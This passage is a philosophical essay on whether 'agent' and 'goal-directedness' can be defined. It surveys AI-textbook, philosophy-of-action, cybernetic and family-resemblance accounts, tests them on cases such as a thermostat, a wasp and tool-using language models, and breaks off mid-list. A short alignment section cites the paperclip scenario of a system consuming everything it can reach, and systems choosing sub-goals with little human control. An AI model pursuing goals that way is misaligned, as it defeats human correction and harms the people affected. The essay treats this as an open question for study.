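# Family-Resemblance, Cluster and Prototype Accounts of Agency

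## What a definition of "agent" would have to do

An agent is a thing that acts, usually in pursuit of goals, and agency is the property of being one. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists use these words for people, bacteria, firms and computer programs, but no definition is accepted across these fields. Perhaps nobody has found the right one yet, or perhaps there isn't one and something looser unites the category, such as overlapping similarities, resemblance to a few typical examples, scores on several scales, or the reactions of whoever is classifying.

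Six cases make it possible to compare the proposals.

- A thermostat, which measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off.
- An insect. The sphex wasp is a good one, because Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, describe its behaviour closely. The wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, comes out and pulls the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will do so dozens of times.
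- A human being.
- A company.
- A chatbot that only answers. Behind it is a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, which gives one reply to each message and does nothing in between.
- The same model running for hours with tools. Here a scaffold, meaning software around the model, adds memory, lets the model search the web or run programs, and feeds the results back to it until the task is done.

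### Concepts and their conditions

To define "agent" is to give an account of a concept, and philosophers disagree about what concepts are. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2023) sets out three main answers. A concept may be a mental representation, one of the pieces from which thoughts are built. It may be an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw inferences about them. Or it may be an abstract object, the meaning that a word expresses. The way people sort examples is direct evidence about a concept if concepts are in people's heads, but much weaker evidence if concepts are abstract objects. On any of these views, one can ask about a concept's extension, which is everything to which it could apply.

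The classical view, which goes back to Socrates' questions about piety and courage, is that every complex concept has necessary and sufficient conditions that determine what falls under it. A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to fall under the concept. Conditions are jointly sufficient if anything that meets all of them falls under it. "Even number" fits this view, since a number is even if and only if it is whole and divisible by two. Counterexamples show that a definition is wrong. "Whole number" is too broad a definition of "even number" because it includes 3, and "whole number divisible by four" is too narrow because it excludes 6.

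"Game" is much harder to define. If a game is a contest between players, the card game patience doesn't count. If a game is anything people do for amusement, sunbathing counts and a professional's chess match may not. Ludwig Wittgenstein made the example famous by suggesting that games have no common feature, only a family resemblance.

An imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, a definition is meant to be a necessary truth, covering every possible member of the category as well as those that happen to exist. This requirement matters in practice for "agent", because engineers keep building candidates that nobody had in mind when the older definitions were written. A definition must also avoid circularity, and many proposals do not. Defining an agent as a being with the capacity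 to act explains little if the only way to tell an action from a mere event is that an agent did it.

The classical view is attractive because a single set of conditions would explain how people learn a concept, how they sort things under it, and what it refers to. But its record is poor. Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and they have not agreed on a replacement since. Psychologists also object that the view doesn't explain why people find some members of a category more typical than others. As Margolis and Laurence point out, these failures may mean that definitions are hard to find, or that many concepts don't have them.

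### Three definitions

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything "that can be viewed as perceiving its environment" through sensors and acting on that environment through actuators. They describe its behaviour with an agent function, which assigns an action to every possible percept sequence, the complete history of what the agent has perceived. For a simple thermostat, the function turns the heating on below the set temperature and off above it.

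All six cases pass. The wasp and the human have sense organs and limbs. The chatbot qualifies because Russell and Norvig count keystrokes as percepts and text on a screen as action. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* starts from a similarly wide definition and lists thermostats, companies and countries as agents. It also includes a diagnostic advice system that perceives and acts only through the people who use it, much like a chatbot that only answers.

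Almost anything meets this definition. Even a pocket calculator does, since one can view it as choosing to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", although Russell and Norvig admit that this hardly helps anyone understand calculators. They say the notion is meant as a tool for analysing systems, not for separating agents from everything else. They care instead about which agents are rational and how autonomous they are. A rational agent picks the action that it can expect to score best on some performance measure, which a designer usually supplies. An agent is more autonomous the more it relies on its own percepts rather than on what the designer built in. The wasp has little autonomy because it never learns that its routine is failing, but it is still an agent.

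Philosophers of action usually require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception, which derives from Elizabeth Anscombe's and Donald Davidson's work in the 1950s and 1960s, ties agency to the capacity to act intentionally, and intentional action to acting for reasons. Unintended deeds also count as actions if they derive from intended ones. For example, someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar has performed the action of alerting the burglar. Most philosophers who hold this conception add a causal theory, on which an action is intentional if the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like Davidson's climber, who intends to loosen his hold on a rope supporting another man and is so unnerved by the intention that his hands slip.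 The slip is not an action, even though his intention caused it.

Humans pass easily. Whether anything else does depends on what it takes to have a belief or an intention, and there is no agreement on that. Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe such states wherever doing so successfully predicts behaviour. Nothing obvious excludes AI systems on that test, and Dennett was willing to treat even a thermostat this way. Realists require internal states that really represent the world. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, which rules out the wasp. Others credit animals with beliefs and desires when that best explains what they do, but the wasp is a weak candidate even then, because a fixed routine explains its repeated checking at least as well as a belief about the burrow does.

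Companies raise the question of whether a group can have intentions. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* argues that the intention-based notion cannot show that groups, or systems that combine people and machines, are autonomous agents. Language models are also disputed. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) do not think these models are agents, but they grant that the models would comfortably count as agents if thinking consisted of drawing inferences from representations of the world. For example, a model that reads a forecast of rain can infer that its user should take an umbrella.

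The third definition does not appeal to mental states. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) looked for what existing definitions in robotics, biology and cognitive science had in common, and found that they describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They turned this into three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient.

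The condition they call individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A living cell, by contrast, produces its own membrane and the chemistry inside it. If an agent needed an observer to single it out, they argue, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

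Interactional asymmetry means that the system must be the source of its activity. They express this in equations. Write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment and Q for the conditions under which the two affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

So far neither side has priority. A further equation, Δp = H_T(S), where p is some part of Q, introduces the asymmetry. For a period T, the state of the system changes the conditions of the interaction itself. In their example, someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it go through almost the same physics on the way down, but the diver's muscles caused the fall.

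Normativity requires that a system regulate what it does by its own norms. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body, but they serve no norm and are not actions. For simple organisms, the norm comes from the risk of falling apart. A bacterium that stops finding sugar dies, so it ought to find sugar for its own sake and not for an observer's. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. A kitten warmed by its mother does not, because the mother supplies the warmth, even though it serves the kitten's own needs. The kitten is still an agent in other interactions, since the full definition calls a system an agent only with respect to a particular interaction.

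On this account the thermostat is not an agent, because a factory made it and a householder chose the temperature. The wasp counts as one because it is a living thing that regulates its interactions with its surroundings, although Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to treat reflexes that run independently of the rest of the organism. They do not require agents to be alive, and they allow that networks of social habits might sustain themselves, but they leave collective agency for later work. Because the three conditions do not mention being alive, Tomczyk thinks they can be used to show that groups are agents.

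Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models. A model does not produce or maintain itself, and it is not clear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the network that processes it, or the hardware underneath. Its norms come from the training objective that its developers set. It produces output only when prompted. Tools, memory and repeated action help only with this last condition, since a model that writes its own next instructions is to some extent the source of what it does. The other two conditions remain unmet however competent the model becomes, because neither concerns competence.

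The argument for this definition has two weaknesses. Its proponents claim that the three conditions are sufficient because they find it very hard to conceive of something that meets them and is not an agent, but this is only a report of what they can imagine. They also admit that the modeller often chooses whether a change counts as altering the conditions of an interaction or as another move within it, so the definition partly depends on an observer, which it was meant to avoid.

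| Case | Can be viewed as perceiving and acting | Acts on intentions or reasons | Minimal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No, except on Dennett's test | No |
| Insect | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Disputed | Left open |
| Chatbot that only answers | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Same model with tools | Yes | Disputed | No |

Only the human gets a plain yes in every column. The other differences are not just a matter of some definitions being stricter than others, because each of the last two columns can accept a system that the other rejects. A philosopher who follows Davidson will reject the insect, which passes as a minimal agent, and one who follows Dennett may accept the chatbot, which does not. Companies now sell language models with tools as "agents" to distinguish them from ordinary chatbots, but the two get the same verdict under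 each of the three definitions, as the bottom two rows show. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, avoid the problem by giving up on a canonical definition and asking how far a system has each of several capacities, such as planning and learning.

### Why alignment researchers ask

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and many of its arguments are about agents with goals. In the standard example, a powerful system with the goal of making paperclips uses up everything it can reach to make more of them. Proposed remedies include teaching a system the right goals, keeping its goals open to correction, and building systems that do not pursue goals at all. The last remedy requires a way to tell whether a system pursues goals. Some researchers therefore hold that confusion about "goal" and "agent" must be cleared up before anyone can judge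 the arguments. Others care about a definition only to the extent that it helps identify dangerous systems.

A definition used in warnings about AI has to help separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, though ordinary usage doesn't require this. If nearly everything is an agent, a warning about agents covers thermostats and doesn't help identify which systems to worry about. The minimal definition is too narrow for this purpose, since no language model meets it, with or without tools. The warnings may still apply to language models. Chai and Railton locate much of the risk in systems that choose their own sub-goals and plans with little human control, and a system can do this while a person supplies the final goal. Barandiaran and colleagues do not expect their minimal definition to fit every legitimate use of the word. It may work well for studying simple organisms but not for deciding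 which machines are dangerous.

### Definition, degree and vagueness

Arguments about agency often merge three questions. The first is whether agency has a definition, meaning conditions that all agents and only agents meet. The second is whether agency comes in degrees, so that a wasp might be less of an agent than a human and not merely a less able one. The third is whether the boundary is vague, so that some cases would stay unsettled even if everyone knew all the facts about them.

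The answers can vary independently. "Bachelor" can be defined as "unmarried man", but its boundary is vague because there is no exact moment when a boy becomes a man. "Full", said of a glass, comes in degrees without being vague. For example, a 200 ml glass containing 150 ml is three-quarters full. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists precision as a further demand that some philosophers make of a definition, separate from necessary and sufficient conditions, and one can require the conditions without requiring precision.

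Accounts of agency combine the answers in different ways. Barandiaran and colleagues set strict conditions and also hold that normativity can be stronger or weaker in different systems. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree and set no strict conditions. So people may hesitate to call the tool-using model an agent for different reasons. They may have no definition to apply, or they may have one and think the model is an agent to a small degree. Or their definition may contain a phrase like "norms of its own", and they cannot say whether that includes a goal the model acquired in training and now pursues without further instruction.

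## The view that goal-directedness can be defined by behaviour, and the counterexamples

If an agent is a thing that pursues goals, a definition of "agent" is only as clear as the definition of "goal". Between the 1940s and the 1970s, several scientists and philosophers tried to define goal-directedness by what a system does, without mentioning its thoughts or its builder's intentions. Their approach, which philosophers call the systems approach, grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

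A behavioural definition of goal-directedness has several attractions. It can explain what a falcon and a heat-seeking missile share, although they are made of different things, because both change course when their target moves. It also avoids an old puzzle. If a falcon turns left in order to catch a pigeon, the catch seems to explain the earlier turn, as if the future could cause the present, but a behavioural definition refers only to ordinary causes. Scientists can test whether a system is goal-directed by putting it in different situations and seeing where it ends up. The answer doesn't depend on what a designer wanted. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, repeats an example from two of the approach's founders, in which a weapon might reliably seek out people its designer never meant to harm.

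These writers wanted to define goals, which differ from functions. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that one can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Only things that happen or act, such as a hunt or the regulation of body temperature, can have goals.

A falcon hunting a pigeon and the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water are two useful examples for comparing the definitions. When a mammal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the level is near 90% again.

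### Four definitions

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow 1943) started the programme by dividing behaviour into kinds. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone behaves passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the thing stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the thing responds to the gap between its present state and the goal in a way that reduces the gap.

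The falcon fits this account well. It sees how far its course is from the pigeon's and turns to reduce the error. If it heads for where the pigeon will be, it also predicts, as a cat does when it runs towards where a mouse will be. The blood system fits too, since the error is the difference between the present water level and 90%. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also write of "signals from the goal", and a level of 90% is not an object that could send signals.

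In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague, but kept the notion of purpose because people acting voluntarily choose a goal, not particular movements. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the drinking, and the muscle movements follow. This first behavioural definition therefore still relied on an observer's interpretation and on an analogy with people, both of which later definitions tried to avoid.

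In 1950 the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a condition that he called directive correlation. It concerns an earlier event C, the state of the environment E and the response R that follow it, and a later outcome G. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to G, if two things hold:

- R and E together bring about G.
- If C had been different, within some range, both E and R would have been different too, and they would still have matched in a way that brought about G.

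For the falcon, C is the pigeon's position at one moment. It affects where the pigeon will be a second later (E) and, through the falcon's eyes, how the falcon turns (R). If the pigeon had been further to the left, E and R would both have changed and the falcon would still have caught it. For the blood, C is a drink of water, E is the extra water that enters the blood, R is the kidneys working faster, and G is a water level near 90%. After a bigger drink, more water would have entered the blood and the kidneys would have removed more.

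Sommerhoff also argued for describing animals by their goals, as *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recounts. If an experimenter floods a maze after a rat has learnt where the food is, the rat will swim to the food box. The rat never practised those movements, so a list of trained movements does not explain its behaviour. Reaching the food is the only thing the running and the swimming have in common.

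The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite centred his definition of goal-directed behaviour on plasticity. He used the term "variancy" for the collection of all the sets of conditions under which a piece of behaviour would reach its goal. Behaviour is plastic if its variancy has more than one member, meaning that it can reach the goal by several routes, and the more members there are, the more plastic it is. For example, a falcon can reach a pigeon from many points in the sky, in still air or in wind, and the blood can return to 90% from above or below.

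Ernest Nagel gave the fullest version of this view in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in two lectures of 1977. He described a system S by the states of its parts, written (A_x, B_y, C_z), and picked out a state G of the whole system. For the blood, A could be the rate at which the kidneys remove water, B the rate at which the muscles release it, and G a water content of about 90%. A primary variation is a change in one part that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed the same. His account has three conditions.

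- **Plasticity.** The system reaches G from different starting points or by different routes.
- **Persistence.** When a primary variation occurs, within a certain range K, the other parts change so that the system remains in G or returns to it. The same applies to disturbances from outside.
- **Orthogonality.** The variables that control the system are independent, so that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

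The falcon shows persistence because it changes course when the pigeon swerves. It also meets the orthogonality condition, because the laws of physics don't tie its direction of flight to the pigeon's position. A drugged falcon, for example, would not turn at all. The blood system persists when the animal drinks, and it meets the orthogonality condition because either organ could in principle work at any rate, whatever the other is doing. Nagel also allowed goal-directedness to come in degrees. The wider the range K, the more strongly the system is organised towards its goal, and no particular width marks where goal-directedness begins.

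### The marble in the bowl

Nagel added orthogonality because plasticity and persistence alone count too many processes as goal-directed. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, wherever it starts and however often someone disturbs it. A pendulum likewise returns to rest after a gust of wind. The marble is plastic and persistent with respect to reaching the bottom, but hardly anyone would say that this is its goal. Nagel saw that nearly every process that returns to an equilibrium would qualify, and that the term "goal-directed" could not distinguish between processes if it applied to nearly all of them.

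Orthogonality was meant to exclude the marble. The marble's distance from the bottom determines, by the laws of motion, how strongly it is pulled back, so the two cannot vary independently. Nagel contrasted the marble with the Watt governor of a steam engine, a device whose arms spread as the engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms.

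But Nagel's wording does not settle which variables have to be independent, and Bedau works through the possible readings in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. He calls the forces that push a system away from its supposed goal "deflecting forces" and those that bring it back "restoring forces". Every reading either includes something that has no goal or excludes something that has one.

| Possible requirement | What goes wrong |
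|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band, because gravity affects it and so does the local temperature, which changes the band's length |
| At least two independent restoring forces | It admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath |
| Independent restoring forces that are coordinated | It excludes the blood system, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water level and not to each other |
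| Restoring forces independent of deflecting forces | It excludes most real cases, because a working system matches its corrections to the disturbances |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself produces | It admits the marble, because smashing the bowl destroys the balance just as disconnecting a governor does |
| No simple and direct causal link between disturbance and correction | It admits a very complicated pendulum, such as one whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

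Nagel proposed the fifth requirement in 1977, in reply to earlier criticism. Bedau concludes that no amount of added complexity will turn a pendulum into a system with a goal. His examples support this for the kinds of complexity he tries, but they are weaker against the older idea of feedback. A governor or a thermostat has one part that registers the error and another that acts on it, and a marble has neither. Requiring such a mechanism would exclude the marble, but the definition would no longer be purely behavioural, because one would have to look inside a system to see whether it had a goal.

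One could also accept that the marble is goal-directed. Nagel's range K already allows for degrees, and some recent philosophers hold that goal-directedness occurs throughout the non-living world. The marble would then have a goal to a very small degree, since it returns only from places inside the bowl. This view has the drawback that Nagel named, which resembles the problem with Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent: even a pocket calculator meets it.

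Bedau thinks the marble lacks something else: value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anything. To test the idea, he imagines an animal that has a marble in a bowl-shaped organ and uses it to keep its balance. The marble moves exactly as before, but it now has a function and belongs to a system with a goal, because its movement is good for the animal.

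He counts a behaviour as "good for" a thing only if the thing has interests of its own, whatever anyone else wants from it, and the behaviour promotes them. Water is good for a plant but not for a whirlpool in a draining bath, which has no interests even though it needs water to continue. This condition is close to the normativity that Barandiaran and colleagues require of minimal agents. He denies that his account puts teleology outside science, because botanists can find out by observation whether a plant is flourishing.

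The proposal explains the contrast between the marble and the organ, but it is only part of a definition. Rain benefits plants without having the goal of watering them, so the benefit has to play an appropriate role, which he does not specify. The organ also counts only as part of a creature that already has goals. An account of value would have to explain how the creature comes to have them.

### Goals that are never reached

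The marble shows that plasticity and persistence are not sufficient. Cases of failure suggest that they are not necessary either. In the founding paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it turns too sharply, it swings past the light, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and swings further the other way, until it misses altogether. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The water spills, but the patient was plainly trying to drink.

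Neither the machine nor the patient stays on course when disturbed, so neither satisfies the persistence condition. They don't clearly satisfy the feedback condition either. The paper explains the overshooting as negative feedback that becomes positive at certain frequencies, and when that happens the behaviour no longer counts as teleological by the paper's own definition.

A behavioural definition can allow for failure by appealing to the record of similar systems. On this view, a falcon that misses today is still hunting because falcons sometimes catch pigeons. The critic Lowell Nissen called such theories "trial and success" theories, and they cannot account for a system that never succeeds. A salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, when no route leads there and no signals from it can guide the fish. Okasha also points out that people often pursue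 something briefly and then lose interest, so persistence is a poor description of much human action, even though human action is the clearest case of having goals.

Israel Scheffler considered dropping the requirement that the system reach its goal, but this raises a different problem. In his example, a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. If no mouse ever comes out, the crouching is compatible with waiting for a mouse, but also with waiting for a bird. Without success to identify the goal, there are indefinitely many candidates. The behavioural theorists could not answer that the cat wants a mouse, because they were trying to explain goals without relying on wants or intentions, which are already directed at ends.

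Critics and defenders next thought of repairing the definition by including what the system would do as well as what it does. On this version, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that came out of the hole, adjusting its movements as necessary. Sommerhoff's definition already contained a clause of this type. The repair also helps with the salmon, since the fish would reach the stream if the stream still flowed. Tugby thinks this is the most promising way to define goals in terms of behaviour, but argues that it probably fails.

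### The parallel with dispositions

Tugby's argument relies on a debate about dispositions, such as fragility (the disposition to break) and solubility (the disposition to dissolve). Philosophers once hoped to define these by counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if something else happened. On this view, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. From the 1990s onwards, three types of counterexample undermined this definition, and he matches each type with a problem about goals that critics had often noticed years earlier.

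A fink removes a disposition just when it would show itself. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Similarly, suppose that the cat's owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and that the cat would then forget the mouse. The cat is waiting for a mouse, even though it would not catch one if one appeared.

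David Lewis replied to the problem of finks by requiring that the object keep the internal properties that give it the disposition for as long as the process takes. Similarly, the cat must keep certain psychological and physical properties until it catches the mouse. This requirement excludes the salmon, but the definition becomes circular unless the psychological properties can be specified without mentioning that the cat wants a mouse.

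An antidote can stop a disposition from producing its usual result while leaving the object unchanged. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but not if boron rods absorb the radiation. Tugby makes a similar point about goals by adapting the case of a bird of prey that systematically wounds its prey when it is trying to kill. Suppose that the prey where it lives cast strange shadows that disorient the bird. It would fail to kill them, even though it is as skilled and hungry as before.

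Mimickers cause the opposite problem, where the counterfactual is true but the disposition is absent. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because it makes an irritating sound and a man nearby who hates that sound would tear it apart. Scheffler's crouching cat is a parallel case for goals. If a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go for it just as persistently, so the counterfactual definition implies that the cat is crouching there for cream, which it isn't.

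The philosopher Andrew Woodfield suggested, on behalf of the behavioural theorists, adding a clause that the behaviour would end in the goal if there were no obstacles. This clause requires an account of what counts as an obstacle, and there are too many obstacles to list. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome would happen unless something stopped it, which is true of every outcome.

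David Manley and Ryan Wasserman make a more promising proposal, that a thing has a disposition if it would show it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A cat that would catch the mouse in most cases, though not in the one with the salmon, would then count as hunting mice. But the cat would also go for cream in most cases, so the proposal answers the fink counterexamples but not the mimicker. It also has critics in the literature on dispositions.

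Tugby does not claim to have proved that a counterfactual definition is impossible. The parallel with fragility is good evidence that such a definition is hard to repair, since many philosophers have looked for a repair in that simpler case and not agreed on one. It is not evidence that goals are unreal, since few of those who gave up defining fragility by counterfactuals concluded that glasses are not fragile.

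### Looking inside the system

If behaviour does not settle what a system's goal is, perhaps something inside the system does. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process has an endpoint and follows a program, a set of instructions that evolved by natural selection and exists before the process begins. A program guides salmon towards the stream where they hatched, even if the stream no longer exists. A program may be closed, with all the instructions fixed in the genes, or open, with room for what the animal learns. Mayr thought feedback only makes such processes more precise.

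Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, lists three objections Nagel made to this view. First, people do not normally appeal to programs when they judge that something is goal-directed. Second, having a program is not sufficient for goal-directedness, because the knee-jerk reflex follows a program but has no goal. Third, the distinction between open and closed programs is hard to apply. According to Okasha, Nagel also argued that Mayr's way of excluding merely automatic processes would exclude clocks, which Mayr wanted to include.

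Nagel objected to Mayr's view mainly because nobody can observe the program, so judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. People can tell that a liquid is water by its look and taste, even though its chemistry is what makes it water. The knee-jerk is a better objection, but Nagel denied that it has a goal because it lacks persistence, so the example will persuade only people who already share his judgement about reflexes. Okasha rejects Mayr's view for a different reason. Genes respond to triggers in their surroundings and do not contain a fixed plan that starts and steers the whole process, so the "program" is at best a metaphor.

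He would keep Mayr's idea that the common factor is internal but replace the program with a representation. On this proposal, a system is goal-directed if it has an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause its behaviour. For example, the system might compare its present state with the represented one and act to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious. Cognitive scientists already explain perception and movement by brain states that represent things without the person being aware of them.

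Requiring a goal-directed system to represent its goal handles most of the cases that defeated the behavioural definitions. The marble represents nothing. The patient with the shaking hand represents drinking, the salmon can represent a stream that no longer exists, and the cat represents a mouse and not cream. But this requirement may not cover everything that biologists have called goal-directed. A tadpole develops into a frog despite disturbances, but including it would mean saying that its genes represent the adult frog, which is much more disputed than saying that brains represent the world. Simple machines raise a similar question. The philosopher Fred Adams suggested that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, but critics answer that the dial represents something only to the people who read it.

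The problem of the cat may also arise for its inner state, because something has to make that state represent a mouse and not, say, any small edible animal. If what the cat would chase determines what the state represents, the proposal relies on the same counterfactuals as before. It therefore needs a theory of representation that does not itself rely on goals. Okasha accepts that the search may fail, and thinks that if it does, we should treat goal-directedness as something people project onto nature.

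### Goals as powers

Tugby draws a different lesson from the debate about dispositions. Many philosophers who gave up on defining dispositions by counterfactuals came to regard them as real, basic properties, which they call powers. A power is by its nature a power for some result, even if that result never occurs. Salt that never touches water is still soluble. The counterfactuals are true because of the power, but the power can still be present in odd circumstances where they are false.

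He suggests that goal-directedness is a plastic and persistent power of this kind in a complex system. Failure is then no longer a special problem, because the cat at the empty hole still has a power directed at catching mice, just as salt has one directed at dissolving. The account also allows for degrees of goal-directedness, just as one glass can be more fragile than another.

But most powers have nothing to do with goals. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, objects to accounts that equate the two, using the example of an electron, which has the power to repel other electrons but does not strive to repel them and has no better or worse ways of doing so. Tugby tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the power be plastic and persistent. He leaves open how plastic and persistent it must be, and notes that with a low threshold most or all powers would count. The marble's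 tendency to roll back to the bottom of its bowl is also a power, and it is plastic and persistent within limits. The account solves the problem of failure, but it needs a further answer to the problem that Nagel introduced orthogonality to solve.

It may also have trouble with impossible goals, as Tugby acknowledges. Amateur mathematicians have spent years trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, which cannot be done. They had this goal, but it is odd to say they had a power to achieve it. An account based on representation avoids this problem because people can represent things that cannot exist.

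Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to explain error without appealing to representation or basic powers. On their account, an animal's goals and habits of movement depend on one another, and failure is a breakdown in the coordination between the two. In their main example, babies mistakenly keep reaching for a toy where they found it before, even though they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere.

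### How much the counterexamples prove

Some of the counterexamples are less damaging than others. In 2006 John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan proposed, roughly, that a thing is directed at a place if, at every moment, its path over the next short while takes it towards that place at least as fast as any other path open to it. Kodaj replies with an imaginary stone that falls towards the centre of the Earth this way, except that every five seconds it jumps almost the whole distance to the Moon. Under the definition, the stone has the wrong goal between jumps. A reviewer objected that no stone could behave like this, and Kodaj answered that a definition must hold for physically impossible things too. Someone who only wants a definition for actual animals and machines could ignore the stone, but not the marble or the salmon.

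The counterexamples also depend on knowing in advance which things have goals, and the writers in this debate don't always agree about that. Mayr wanted to include clocks, but Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded them. Nagel observed in 1961, in a passage Suppes quotes, that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed and stopped doing so when physics improved. He thought it an open question whether the present distinction always has an objective basis.

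Most of the failed definitions had to explain goals without using any related notion, such as wanting, purpose or interest. A definition can give necessary and sufficient conditions without doing this. For example, if having a goal consists in having a certain kind of inner representation, that is a definition, even if nobody can explain representation in purely physical terms. These failures therefore count most heavily against definitions in terms of outward behaviour alone. Each of those failed on particular cases, and nobody has produced a general argument that the next one must fail too. Some philosophers nevertheless take the repeated failures as a sign that the things we call goal-directed have no single feature in common.

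## The view that agents share only a family resemblance

In sections 65 to 71 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a critic who complains that he has described many uses of language without saying what they all have in common. Wittgenstein replies that they have no one thing in common, and that we call them all "language" because they are related to each other in many different ways. He uses games to illustrate this.

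He then tells the reader to look at actual games instead of assuming that they must all have something in common. Board games share some features with card games, but other features drop out and new ones appear. Chess has a winner and a loser, whereas a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, though of very different kinds. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is fun, but nobody competes. Family members similarly resemble each other in overlapping ways, some in build, some in eye colour and some in how they walk. Wittgenstein also compares such a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even though no fibre runs through its whole length.

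Wittgenstein doesn't think this makes "game" a defective word. We explain it by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are games, and people can understand it without a rule worked out in advance. If a parent asks someone to show the children a game, and that person teaches them to gamble with dice, the parent can truthfully say that this wasn't the sort of game they meant, even if dice had never crossed their mind. We can draw a sharp boundary for a particular purpose, as when we define a pace as exactly 75 centimetres, but people could measure in paces before anyone defined one that way.

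"Agent" may work the same way. Someone explaining the word might point to a person, a dog and perhaps a company. A person keeps a body alive, as a dog does, and draws up budgets and signs contracts, as a company does, but the dog and the company have much less in common. On this view, each definition that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed picks out a real similarity among some agents, such as acting for reasons or regulating oneself, but it is a mistake to expect all agents to share it.

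### Cluster concepts

Wittgenstein did not say how many similarities are enough. Two later versions of the idea are stricter, one from biology and one from the philosophy of art.

The philosopher of biology Morton Beckner described polytypic classes in *The Biological Way of Thought* (1959). A class is polytypic with respect to a set of properties if each member has many of the properties and each property belongs to many of the members. It is fully polytypic if, in addition, no property belongs to every member. Biologists, who later preferred the word "polythetic", found the concept useful because living things vary so much. For example, bacteriologists often identify a species by a set of tests, and a strain can fail one of them and still belong to the species.

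In 2000 the philosopher Berys Gaut proposed that "art" is a cluster concept. Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, restate his account as four conditions on a list of features:

- Anything with all the features falls under the concept.
- Some smaller sets of the features are also sufficient, though it may be unsettled exactly which ones.
- No single feature is necessary.
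- Anything that falls under the concept has at least one of the features.

Gaut's list for art has ten features, including beauty, the expression of emotion, intellectual challenge, skill, and the intention to make a work of art. He argues from cases that none of them is necessary. Ancient Egyptian art, for example, is beautiful and skilful and belongs to an established form, but it did not aim to challenge the intellect or express an individual point of view, and its makers did not intend to produce "art". Since a work can have all ten features or lack any one of them, there are at least eleven ways to be art. Gaut does accept one necessary condition, that an artwork must be the product of an action. In *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (2005), he concludes that because "art" is a cluster concept, it cannot be defined.

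### Four features out of six

That conclusion does not follow, and a small example about agents shows why. Suppose that everyone agreed on six features that count towards being an agent:

1. It senses its surroundings and acts on them.
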